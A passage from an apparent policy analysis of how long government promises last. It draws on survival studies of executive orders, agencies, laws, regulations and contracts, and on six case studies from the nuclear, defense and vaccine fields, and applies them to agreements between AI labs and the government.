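The hazard can vary from year to year. Suppose a condition has a 5 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year, but a 61 percent chance in its fifth year, when a new party takes the White House. Its chance of lasting eight years is again about 27 percent, but its chance of lasting four is 81 percent. A lab that judged the condition by its first four years would think it much safer than it was.

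Researchers often use the Cox model, h(t) = q(t)e^(βx), to find out which events raise the hazard. Here q(t) is the hazard at age t when x is 0, and x represents a circumstance. For example, x might be 1 if the president and the founder belong to opposite parties and 0 if not. Researchers estimate β from the data. If β is 0.52, having a president from the other party multiplies the hazard by e^0.52, or about 1.7.

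### Executive orders

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, so these orders should be among the least durable promises a government makes. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, Thrower (2017) applied survival analysis to orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower's theory is that how long an order lasts depends partly on its own features and partly on the later political climate. It predicts that presidents are more likely to revoke an opponent's orders, and that orders signed under divided government last longer because they tend to be more moderate. The data supported the theory.

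The evidence for the effect of disagreement between presidents is stronger than the evidence for the other effects. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* repeated the analysis with corrected records of about 6,500 orders and 1,600 revocations. The original data had missed 20 revocations and attributed 65 to the wrong president. Correcting these errors changed the results little, but the choice of control variables changed them a lot. The same political condition seemed to lengthen an order's life with one set of controls and shorten it with another.

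One order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23 percent of the revocations in Thrower's data. It revoked more than 360 earlier orders, which the White House described at the time as "obsolete or inactive". A count of revocations therefore mixes real reversals with the removal of outdated orders. It also misses some reversals, because a president can stop enforcing an order without revoking it.

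Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of the orders signed between 1937 and January 2021, but they also change orders without revoking them. According to *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on the limits of presidential power, presidents later altered half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31 percent, amended 21 percent and superseded 9 percent, and some orders fell into more than one of these groups. Most amendments were modest, and fewer than 1 percent essentially rewrote an order. The manuscript also reports that presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile or united Congress, or when much of the public disapproved of them.

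Thrower has noted that recent presidents have revoked orders mostly in their first year. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. On 20 January 2025 alone, Trump rescinded 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda, according to a later order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025). Biden's 2023 order on AI was one of them. The 2025 figure includes memoranda and the earlier ones don't, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a hazard rate averaged over eight decades is too low for an order signed today.

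Biden's treatment of Trump's first-term orders suggests the same. A copy of Wikipedia's *List of executive orders in the first Trump presidency* lists 72 of the 220 orders, or 33 percent, as revoked by January 2025. Historically, presidents revoked about 11 percent of the orders signed in the previous term. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the historical one includes terms in which the same president or party stayed in power, and the Wikipedia one is an unofficial count of all revocations since 2017.

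Lowande and Poznansky also separated orders that released, moved or assigned government property or staff, such as by selling land, from orders that set rules for officials to follow, such as by creating an advisory committee. About 41 percent of orders were in the first group, and presidents revoked 21 percent of them, compared with 30 percent of the others. With controls for politics, an order in the first group was about 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term. They classified most orders automatically from words in their titles, so they measured what an order was meant to do and could not check whether officials did it.

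Two of their cases show why the distinction matters. In 2015 Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets that the Pentagon had passed to local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this changed little besides the rule. By then the Pentagon had scrapped most of the equipment, and the National Guard in Michigan had blown up old armoured vehicles as target practice. Obama also ordered the prison at Guantanamo Bay, which held about 240 people in January 2009, to close within a year. He never managed to close it, because his predecessor had already put the prisoners there and they had to be moved somewhere else.

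Most government promises to AI labs are of the more fragile kind. A limit on surveillance, for example, works only if officials obey it every day, and a new leader can end it by telling them to stop obeying it. By contrast, a later president can cancel future safety tests but can't undo one that has already taken place.

An order can also last because it creates supporters. *Persistent Unilateral Action* offers a theory in which a weak group gains from a president's policy, grows stronger, and can then resist a hostile successor. The paper suggests that this may have happened with cannabis legalization but not with abortion policy. If the theory is right, an audit requirement is more likely to last than a usage restriction, such as a limit on surveillance. Auditors earn money from audits and will lobby to keep them, while the people protected by a surveillance limit may never learn that it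 exists.

### Agencies, programs and laws

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study understated how often government agencies close, because its sample left out every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. Only 27 of the 421 agencies in the sample had closed, which supported political scientists' long-held belief that agencies almost never do. Judging AI agreements only by the ones still in force would likewise understate how often they end.

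Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, listed every agency in the *United States Government Manual* that the government created between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory, research and some other special bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. Lewis's text gives this share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The main analysis covers 6,477 agency-years, so agencies closed at an average rate of about 3.9 percent a year. At that rate, half of all agencies would last about 17 years.

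A president from the other party raised the hazard by about 67 percent, and it was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. It more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the other party's full control. Wars also led presidents to reshuffle agencies, and the hazard was more than twice as high in wartime.

The most useful finding for AI policy is that, with other factors held equal, agencies Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close in any year as agencies the executive created alone. Suppose a statutory testing body starts with a 4 percent annual risk of closing and a similar body created by the executive starts with 8 percent. After four years, a president from the other party takes office, which raises both risks by 67 percent. After eight years, the statutory body has a 64 percent chance of still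 existing, and the other has a 40 percent chance.

That comparison probably overstates the effect of the statute itself. Congress may legislate mainly for agencies that already have broad support, and those would last longer anyway. Lewis controlled for whether an agency had its own line in the budget and whether it was temporary, but support is harder to measure.

It is also unclear how much an agency's closure matters. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if it lost its name, location and some of its functions. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over the remaining work. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff moved to the US Geological Survey. Conversely, an AI testing body could keep its name, staff and budget while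 a new director drops the tests that labs had agreed to, and it would still count as surviving under Lewis's definition.

This problem makes comparisons between instruments unreliable. If presidents revoke 11 percent of orders in the next four-year term, the hazard is about 3 percent a year, which is lower than the hazard for agencies. The difference probably arises because an agency needs money every year, which gives its opponents regular chances to attack it, while an order that is no longer followed can stay on the books without funding. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that executive orders are the safer form of promise.

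An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age, but it doesn't simply fall as the agency gets older. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) assume that creating an agency is risky, closing it is irreversible, and replacing it is expensive. Politicians therefore have a reason to watch an agency for a while before they act. If an AI safety office survives its first two years, that may only be because its opponents were still deciding whether to close it.

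Programs are easier to end than the agencies that run them, since nobody has to abolish an organization. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program's survival and size both depended heavily on how far the current Congress differed in party makeup from the one that had created it. Size matters here because Congress can defeat a promise to test models before release without repealing anything, by funding three testers instead of thirty. The data cover domestic spending, so they offer little evidence about classified defense work.

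In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined which significant acts of Congress later Congresses amended, and found that laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, united ones. Their explanation is that a united coalition can write the law it wants and protect it against change, while a divided one has to accept compromises that somebody will soon want to reopen. The finding is close to the opposite of what the standard advice assumes, which is that if both parties agree to a law, neither will want to undo it.

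This result seems to conflict with Thrower's expectation that orders issued under divided government last longer. Both could be true, because a president acting alone under unified government may write a more extreme order but be unable to entrench it as Congress can entrench a law. However, Maltzman and Shipan counted any amendment, whether it strengthened or weakened the law. An AI testing statute that Congress amended every two years to cover new models would look fragile in their data, even though a lab might consider it a success.

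The way Congress passes a law also seems to affect how long it lasts. *The roots of legislative durability*, a dissertation on federal provisions enacted between 1789 and 2012, found that the longest-lasting ones had gone through lengthy deliberation, usually in several committees, and had come to a vote before the last moments of a session. Durable laws also tended to exclude provisions unrelated to their main subject. A rule on AI added to a large bill at the end of the year might therefore not last as long, although that may be the only way to get it passed.

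### Regulations

Regulations are harder to reverse than executive orders but easier to reverse than laws. An agency can change its own rules without Congress, but in most cases it must publish a proposal, take and answer public comments, and often submit an analysis of costs and benefits to the White House. It may then have to defend its reasoning in court. Many legal scholars complain that these steps have made rulemaking too slow, a problem they call *ossification*.

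Nielson (2018), in *Sticky Regulations*, argues that the delay has an overlooked benefit. Agencies often need companies to make investments that take many years to become profitable, such as developing cleaner cars. Officials can't legally bind their successors, and the Supreme Court held in 2009 that an agency may change course if the new policy is lawful and there are good reasons for it. But if companies know that a reversal will take years, they can invest with more confidence. Slow procedure therefore makes an agency's promises more believable, at the expense of some ability to act quickly, and partly substitutes for the binding rules that Kydland and Prescott wanted.

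The argument is plausible, but Nielson didn't measure whether slow procedure leads to more investment. Scholars even disagree about how slow rulemaking is. One of Nielson's examples, net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), also shows how little protection a few years of delay can give. A reply on Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, calls its history "zigzagging". The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and an appeals court struck down the restored rules in January 2025. Procedure slowed each new majority, but the rules still changed too often for a network owner to plan a ten-year investment around any of them.

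Courts make regulations harder to reverse when agencies take shortcuts. Bethany Davis Noll reviewed litigation over the first Trump administration's regulatory policies in *"Tired of Winning"* (2021) and found that agencies won roughly one in five cases, whereas earlier studies had usually found them winning about 70 percent. Many of the losses came from skipped procedures or poor explanations, which a more careful administration could have avoided. The cases also aren't a random sample, because opponents sue where they expect to win. The result is therefore good evidence that hasty reversals can fail, but weaker evidence about how careful ones fare.

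Government purchasing rules have less of this protection than rules on most subjects. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules about contracts from its usual public comment requirement. A separate statute requires agencies to publish significant procurement rules for comment, but lets them waive this in urgent circumstances. A department head's memo to contracting officers needs no comment period. A safety condition in an ordinary regulation, such as one on medical devices, would be sticky in Nielson's sense, but the department head could withdraw the same condition at any time if it were in a purchasing memo.

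### Contracts

Research on government contracts mostly covers how officials write them and when the parties renegotiate them. Less of it covers how often governments abandon them. Pablo Spiller set out the main theory in *An Institutional Theory of Public Contracts* (2008). A private company can give a trusted supplier a flexible contract and adjust it informally. If an official does this, political rivals and losing bidders can attack any adjustment as favouritism, whether or not it is. The official therefore prefers a contract with detailed rules and little discretion, even if it costs more and works less well.

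Jean Beuve, Marian Moszoro and Stéphane Saussier tested the theory on French car parks in *Political Contestability and Public Contract Rigidity* (2019). Parking is a standard service and all the contracts came from one provider, so they could compare its contracts with public bodies to those with private clients. They used software to search the texts for clauses that signal rigidity, such as penalties and detailed procedures. Public contracts contained more of these clauses than private ones, and more still where local politics was more competitive. The narrow setting makes the comparison easier to interpret, but a car park changes much less during a contract than an AI model does.

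Spiller's theory suggests that officials and labs will want different things from a safety condition. A lab can't foresee every dangerous use, so it may want broad wording and a right to revise its policy. But an official's rivals would attack a contract that let the supplier change the rules partway through. Detailed wording would reduce that risk, but it could be out of date within months. This may be one reason officials find "any lawful use" attractive, since it relies on existing law for the details and leaves nothing for the supplier to decide.

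Parties can renegotiate even a rigidly worded contract. In *Renegotiation of Concession Contracts in Latin America* (2008), José Luis Guasch, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Stéphane Straub studied 307 water and transport concessions from 1989 to 2000. In a concession, a company runs a public service for many years and collects payment from users. Renegotiation was common. Economic shocks and the contract's terms affected how likely it was, and it was less likely where a regulator was already in place.

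The finding about regulators probably carries over to AI, because a permanent body that knows the contract can resist a convenient reinterpretation by either side. The frequency of renegotiation probably doesn't carry over, because AI labs and the Pentagon can leave a contract more easily than a water company and a city can. The company can't move its buried pipes to another city, and the city can't easily find another network. An AI dispute is therefore more likely than a water dispute to end in a separation.

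### Officials who leave

All of these studies examine changes of president, party or Congress. There is much less research on the people below them. Thrower's work on executive orders was about outside pressures, and in a later essay on the blog Notice & Comment, Thrower called for more research on what happens inside the executive branch.

There is some direct evidence on leadership turnover from Britain, where ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements performed no better. New ministers apparently gain more from making visible changes of their own than from keeping something that works. For the same reason, a new official could end an agreement with an AI lab that had met every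 obligation.

In the United States, presidential elections also push out career staff, who don't have to leave when the president does. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied personnel records on millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021). They found that senior career employees left at higher rates at the start of a presidential term, particularly from agencies whose views differed from the new president's. The data predate the staff cuts of 2025 and don't show which policies the departing officials had been protecting. But the officials most likely to leave are often those most committed to the previous policy, so the people who would defend a safety condition can be gone when a new administration reconsiders it.

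Political turnover affects suppliers too. In *Partisan Procurement* (2021), Carl Dahlström, Mihály Fazekas and David Lewis analysed US federal contracts from 2003 to 2015. After the White House changed parties, the set of companies winning contracts changed more than usual, but only in agencies where political appointees had more influence. Offices that serve a whole department were among the most politicized and awarded more contracts without real competition. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which made the 2025 awards to the four AI labs, is such an office. Ordinary contracts have few clauses that political leaders would care about, so the study may understate the risk to a lab whose contract terms have become publicly controversial.

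The effect of turnover depends on how many officials can defend a condition. Suppose three officials negotiated one, and each has a 25 percent chance of leaving in any year. If the condition needs all three, perhaps because each controls a different approval, the chance that all three remain after two years is 0.75^6, or about 18 percent. If any one of them can explain and defend it, the chance that at least one remains is about 92 percent. After four years, the figures are 3 percent and 68 percent. With little effort, a lab can improve the odds that a condition survives by having the agency record the reason for it in the contract file, where successors can read it.

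## Defense, nuclear and vaccine contracts under successive presidents

Histories of individual deals give some idea of why one promise lasts and another fails, which averages over thousands of executive orders and hundreds of agencies can't show. This section compares six deals involving nuclear material, military software and vaccines. In each, a new president or other leader took over, or the existing leaders changed their minds. In one, a company also broke its promise.

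### Spent fuel from nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the Energy Department responsible for the used fuel accumulating at American nuclear plants. Utilities would pay a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and the department would start collecting the fuel by 31 January 1998. From 1983 the department signed more than 69 contracts on these terms.

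The utilities paid, but the department never began collecting the fuel because it had nowhere to put it. In 1987 Congress told it to study only one site for a permanent repository, Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Nevada fought the plan for decades. In 2009 Barack Obama's administration decided to end the project, which the trade publication Exchange Monitor has since described as "unlicensed and unfunded". The government was already 11 years late in collecting the fuel by then, so the change of president didn't cause the breach, but the decision removed the only plan for ending it.

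The utilities sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. Courts treat the delay as a partial breach, so the contracts stay in force and a utility can recover only the costs it has already incurred and must sue again for later ones. Lotshaw (2026) reported in *Nuclear Co. Seeks More Damages For DOE Disposal Delays* that Connecticut Yankee, whose reactor closed in 1996, had asked for a sixth round of damages. Most utilities have settled instead and bill the government for their costs.

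The government had paid $8.9 billion in settlements and $3.3 billion in court judgments by 30 September 2025, a total of $12.2 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The department expects to owe another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion, depending partly on how long the reactors keep running. Cawley (2009), testifying to the House for the Congressional Budget Office, reported that the government had paid $565 million by then. The department expected a much lower total at the time, a little over $12 billion if it began accepting fuel by 2020.

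Even damages on this scale put little pressure on the government to act, because the people who could act don't pay them. The money comes from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that covers court awards against the United States without a new vote in Congress. Neither the Energy Department nor the committees that fund its waste work have to cut other spending. In fiscal 2025 the Judgment Fund paid out about $1.1 billion over spent fuel, while Congress gave the department's waste management program $55 million. Between fiscal 2014 and 2024, according to a chart the Department of Energy (2025) prepared for Wyoming's legislature, the outstanding liability rose from $22.6 billion to $37.6 billion, and Congress appropriated less than $1 billion in total for the spent fuel program. The compensation C in the test is therefore close to zero for the officials and legislators who decide.

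Utilities and state regulators went to court in 2011 over the fee utilities were paying for nuclear waste disposal they weren't getting, and the Department of Energy had to suspend it in 2014 (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026). The Nuclear Waste Fund still held $52.2 billion ten years later.

The government has also weakened its promise for new reactors. It has used an amended contract for them for about 17 years, and the center's researchers argue that the amendments have reduced the original contract's force, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Amended DOE standard contract reduces SNF responsibility, report says*. Similarly, an agency that finds an early agreement with an AI lab expensive may keep paying for it but offer the next lab less.

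### Uranium from Russian warheads

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, equivalent to about 20,000 warheads. Russia would first dilute it into fuel for American power plants. The American company USEC bought the fuel from the Russian company Tenex under a commercial contract that Thomas (2013) dates to 1994. The program became known as Megatons to Megawatts.

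The Megatons to Megawatts program ran for 20 years under Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama, and continued through US-Russian disputes over Kosovo in 1999 and Georgia in 2008. The last shipment left Russia on 14 November 2013, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Last HEU-LEU program shipment to leave Russia* (2013). By then, USEC had bought more than 14,000 metric tons of fuel in a program worth $8 billion, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013). The fuel supplied about a tenth of America's electricity.

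Both sides kept getting something they wanted. Russia earned dollars when its government badly needed them, and World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* notes that Russia also received natural uranium in return. American utilities got fuel, and Washington got Russian bomb material eliminated. A later quarrel couldn't undo the shipments already made, because Russia would have had to enrich the diluted uranium again to turn it back into weapons material.

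The trade also came in small pieces. Spread evenly, 500 metric tons over 20 years is 25 a year, for about $400 million. A government that cheated could have gained one unpaid shipment or kept one payment, and would then have lost all the later ones. Let b be what a side gains from each year of trade, n the number of years left, and g the one-time gain from cheating. Ignoring interest, the side keeps trading as long as

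g < nb.

Suppose each year of trade is worth b = 10 and cheating gains g = 30. With ten years left, the remaining trade is worth 100, so cheating would lose more than it gains. That value falls to 20 with two years left, which is less than the gain from cheating. A deal of this kind is therefore weakest near its end. But USEC and Tenex had signed another ten-year contract in 2011, for ordinary commercial fuel, so they still had business to lose when the last of the warhead uranium arrived.

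Under the US-Russia deal on highly enriched uranium, monitors from each country could visit plants in the other that handled the material, which made cheating easier to detect. The deal also needed presidents to protect its payments. In 2000 Clinton declared a national emergency to stop people with unrelated claims against Russia from seizing them. Such an emergency lapses unless the president renews it every year, but Clinton, Bush and Obama had no reason to drop this one before the program was complete. Bush kept renewing it. Obama issued a replacement order in 2012 and ended the emergency after the program was complete, according to World Nuclear News' *Final line under US-Russia HEU deal*.

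Under a companion agreement signed in 2000, the United States and Russia each promised to dispose of 34 metric tons of plutonium from their weapons programs. Making plutonium into reactor fuel costs more than the fuel is worth, so both countries would lose money on the agreement. The United States moved towards a cheaper disposal method, and Russia objected. In 2016 Russia suspended the agreement, citing this change and wider grievances. The uranium deal had involved the same two countries and the same general aim, so the contrast suggests that profit mattered a good deal.

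### Plutonium in South Carolina

The American share of the plutonium led to a separate dispute between the federal government and South Carolina. In 2002 the Energy Department wanted to close its Rocky Flats site near Denver and move the plutonium stored there to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where it planned to build a plant to turn plutonium into mixed-oxide (MOX) reactor fuel. Governor Jim Hodges worried that the state could never enforce a promise to process the plutonium or take it away. *State of South Carolina v. The United States* (Sweeney, 2019) recounts that he demanded an "ironclad agreement" that would hold up in court whatever happened in Washington.

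Congress passed a statute requiring the department to start removing plutonium from South Carolina if the plant wasn't producing at least one metric ton of fuel a year by January 2011. The department would also have to pay the state $1 million a day, up to $100 million a year, "from funds available to the Secretary". It began shipping plutonium to the site in 2002.

In 2005, three years after the original law and with plutonium already in South Carolina, Congress used a spending bill to push the first deadline back three years and make the first set of payments "subject to the availability of appropriations". South Carolina Senator Lindsey Graham told the Senate that the state would not have accepted the plutonium without the original law. He said he intended to correct the new phrase, but it stayed. This is a clear case of time inconsistency, even though the promise was in a statute, which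 is supposed to be the hardest kind to undo.

The department missed its targets in 2016 and 2017 and paid nothing. South Carolina sued for $200 million and lost. Chief Judge Sweeney of the Court of Federal Claims held that the new phrase limited the debt to whatever Congress had provided for it, which was zero. The department had about $1.9 billion a year for related nonproliferation work, but the budget tables tied that money to particular programs. The state couldn't collect from the Judgment Fund either, because the statute itself limited what the government owed.

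South Carolina did better when it asked for action instead of money. In a separate case, a judge found that the department had unlawfully failed to remove one metric ton of plutonium, according to the U.S. government's *Defendants' Statement Concerning Remedy*. The judge gave the department two years to remove it, and the department complied, sending half a ton to Nevada, which then sued as well. But South Carolina couldn't save the MOX plant, which Energy Secretary Rick Perry cancelled in 2018, when it was about $13 billion over budget and 32 years behind schedule. A federal appeals court held that the state lacked standing to challenge the cancellation (Wynn, 2019).

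In 2005 Congress left in place a clause under which the Department of Energy would owe up to $100 million a year from January 2022 until it had removed all the plutonium it had brought in and not processed. Under the U.S. Code's *Disposition of weapons-usable plutonium at Savannah River Site*, these payments still come "from funds available to the Secretary", so they threatened the department's own budget. The department expected removal to last until 2049 and the payments to total more than $2 billion, according to its *Secretary Brouillette and South Carolina Officials Announce Historic Agreement* (2020).

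The Energy Department settled with South Carolina in August 2020, sixteen months before that clause took effect. The state received $600 million at once and gave up its right to sue over the plutonium until 2037. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the money came from the Judgment Fund, so Congress didn't have to vote for it. Using the fund probably made the settlement appealing to the department, which didn't have to pay a large cost from its own budget.

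The settlement kept some pressure on the department to finish the removal. In 2037 the department must pay a share of the penalties that would have built up since 2022, based on how much of the 9.5 metric tons is left. Fifteen years of penalties come to $1.5 billion, so if the share equals the fraction remaining, each ton still in the state in 2037 will cost the department about $158 million.

In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Energy Department to halt its program for diluting and burying surplus plutonium, and to offer the material to industry for reactor fuel instead. The order, *Reinvigorating the Nuclear Industrial Base* (Federal Register, 2025), makes an exception for the department's "legal obligations to the State of South Carolina". The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2025) links the exception to the 9.5 metric tons, and adds that the department could probably remove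 them in other ways too. Work at the site has continued. *SRNS Fall 2025 Update* (Griffin, 2025) reported that the site's contractor diluted 140 batches in fiscal 2025, against a goal of 120, and made 35 shipments to a repository in New Mexico, against a planned 30.

This is the closest the six cases come to a controlled comparison. In a single sentence, Trump stopped a program but exempted the part that a state could enforce. The comparison is imperfect because his own first administration had signed the settlement and South Carolina's leaders were political allies. Still, the department would have had to pay for abandoning the state's plutonium but not for abandoning the rest.

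### Google and Project Maven

In Project Maven, unlike in the nuclear cases, a company rather than the government made the promise that later became awkward. The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video with machine learning, and Google supplied software as a subcontractor. Press reports valued Google's work at between $9 million and $15 million, a small sum for the company, although internal emails described hopes that it would grow to $250 million a year.

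The project became public in March 2018. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

The Pentagon continued Maven after losing Google as a supplier. Palantir and other companies took on the work, and Maven became a permanent program with its own budget line under Joe Biden. In 2025, during Trump's second term, the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, and the system later reportedly used Anthropic's Claude. Google's refusal kept its engineers off the project, as many of them had asked, but it did little to limit what the military could do because the replacement cost R was low.

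A few days after announcing its withdrawal, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, and that it might adapt its approach as it learned more.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, explained the new principles in a blog post. They cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. In the revised principles Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out weapons. Five months later Google signed its own AI agreement with the Pentagon.

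Pichai was chief executive both when Google made the pledge and when it dropped it, so the policy was reversed without a change of leader. The test for governments fits the company fairly well. Google had more to gain from dropping the pledge in 2025 than in 2018, because military demand for AI was much larger. It owed nobody compensation. Some employees had joined or stayed because of the pledge, but it wasn't in their contracts.

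Google also risked less damage to its reputation, since its rivals had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, though it kept a ban on developing weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies that November. Employees also had less power. When Google workers held sit-ins in April 2024 over a cloud contract with Israel, the company fired about 50 people.

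Google can fairly argue that circumstances had changed and that it had said from the start that its approach might change with them. The government in Kydland and Prescott's patent example could say much the same about its policy. In 2018, people outside the company could not tell whether "we will not pursue" meant never or only for now.

Writing a pledge into a contract solves only part of this problem. A contract can bar a government from using a model for surveillance, but the government and the lab can agree to delete the restriction if both come to find it inconvenient, and the people under surveillance have no say. The Pentagon has the opposite worry, because an agency that has built its work around one lab's model can't be sure the lab's employees will still accept that work next year. Google's withdrawal gave officials a good reason to want more than one supplier.

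### The JEDI cloud contract

The Pentagon learned a similar lesson from the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, its attempt to buy up to $10 billion of cloud computing over ten years from a single company. Google dropped out in October 2018, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. A year later the Pentagon chose Microsoft over Amazon.

Amazon sued in the Court of Federal Claims, arguing that the evaluation contained errors and that Trump, who had often attacked Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, had improperly influenced the choice. The Pentagon's inspector general found no sign of pressure on the officials who compared the bids. But the White House had limited what witnesses could say about their contacts with it, so the inspector general couldn't fully settle the question. In February 2020 a judge ordered the Pentagon to stop work on the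 contract. That September, after reviewing the bids, the Pentagon chose Microsoft again, but the lawsuit continued.

In July 2021, about six months after Biden took office, the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, saying the contract no longer met its needs. In December 2022 it signed a replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Google therefore returned to large-scale military cloud work more than two years before it dropped its weapons pledge.

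The change of president made the cancellation easier, since Biden's officials had no reason to defend a choice their predecessors had spent more than a year fighting over. But the contract's design probably mattered more. A single award worth up to $10 billion gave the losing bidder a strong reason to sue, and the lawsuit froze the work for almost 17 months while the technology and the Pentagon's needs changed.

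Microsoft had little protection because the contract guaranteed it just $1 million, and the $10 billion was only a limit on what the Pentagon could order. A company that hires staff and builds secure data centres in the hope of reaching such a limit is relying on orders the government never promised. Companies take the same risk if they count on receiving the full "up to $200 million" in each of the 2025 AI agreements.

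Dividing the work among four companies made the program more durable and each company easier to replace. An AI lab that restricts how its technology is used would rather be the only supplier. But a sole supplier attracts lawsuits from rivals and attention from politicians, so it may not remain the sole supplier for long.

### Moderna's pandemic flu vaccine

Moderna lost its government funding faster than any of the other companies. On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's second inauguration, the Department of Health and Human Services awarded it about $590 million to speed up work on mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu. H5N1 bird flu was then spreading in American dairy cattle. The money came through an other transaction agreement and added to the department's July 2024 award of $176 million.

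On 28 May Moderna announced that the department had terminated the award, including the government's right to buy the vaccine. The same day, Moderna published early trial results. Three weeks after their second dose, about 98 percent of some 300 healthy volunteers had antibody levels that researchers associate with protection. A department spokesman said a review had found that further investment was not scientifically or ethically justifiable, and called mRNA technology under-tested. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of mRNA vaccines, had become health secretary in February. In August the department said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

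Party alone doesn't explain the 2025 cancellation. In 2020 Trump's first administration committed up to $955 million to developing Moderna's Covid vaccine and then about $1.5 billion for the first 100 million doses. Trump was president again in 2025, but a different person ran the health department, and the need had changed. Thousands of Americans were dying every week in 2020, and the government wanted a vaccine within months. By 2025 the benefit depended on a pandemic that might never come, while cancelling brought an immediate political gain.

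The timing of the award also made it vulnerable. Officials who sign an agreement in their last week won't be in office to defend it, and their successors didn't negotiate it and don't yet depend on it. The new leaders also had alternatives, since other companies already made conventional bird flu vaccines for the government's stockpile, and on 1 May the department had announced its own $500 million program based on whole inactivated viruses.

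Moderna's vaccine project survived because another funder supported it. In December 2025 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that pays for vaccine development, agreed to provide up to $54.3 million for a final-stage trial, less than a tenth of the cancelled award. An AI lab that builds a safety feature for only one agency has no such fallback if the agency loses interest. The feature can outlast the government contract if banks or hospitals also want it.

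### The six cases compared

In the table, "mutual benefit" means both sides still gained from the deal after it was under way. A "supplier" is anyone who could provide what the other side needed, which in the spent fuel case is the government itself.

| Case | Money at stake | Mutual benefit | Penalty in statute | Number of suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent nuclear fuel | $12.2 billion paid, at least $38.6 billion still expected | Weak: the government had the fees and faced only costs | No, but courts award damages | One, the government | Government still in breach, utilities compensated |
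| Megatons to Megawatts | About $8 billion | Strong, renewed with each shipment | No | One | Completed in 2013 |
| South Carolina plutonium | $600 million settlement, plus possible payments from 2037 | Weak once the plutonium had arrived | Yes, $1 million a day | One, the Energy Department | Removal late but under way |
| Project Maven | $9 million to $15 million for Google, later up to about $1.3 billion for Palantir | Strong for the Pentagon, disputed inside Google | No | Several | Google left, the program grew, and Google dropped its pledge |
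| JEDI | Up to $10 billion, with $1 million guaranteed | Strong, but rivals offered the same service | No | One, then four | Cancelled in 2021 and replaced |
| Moderna's flu vaccine | About $590 million | Weak in the view of the new leadership | No | Several makers of flu vaccines | Cancelled after four months |

Whether the government kept a promise seems to have depended more on whether it still benefited than on how much money was involved. It has been breaking the promise with the largest sum in the table since 1998, and the only deal that finished as planned had no statutory penalty. Penalties seem to work when they come out of the decision-makers' own budget, as the one in South Carolina's second clause would have.

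Six chosen cases cannot prove a rule, however. All six are famous, and deals tend to become famous by going unusually well or badly. Many agreements that officials quietly kept or dropped never attract a court case or a news story. The explanations also came after the outcomes, which makes it easy to find a feature that fits. Only one case has a penalty in statute, so the table cannot separate the penalty's effect from that of the determined state government and two senators who backed the agreement. The uranium and plutonium promises also both concern bomb material, which every president wants under control. They may have lasted because of that danger. If so, copying their design would do much less to protect a limit on how an agency uses an AI model.

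## AI safety commitments of 2023 and 2024, and their fate in 2025

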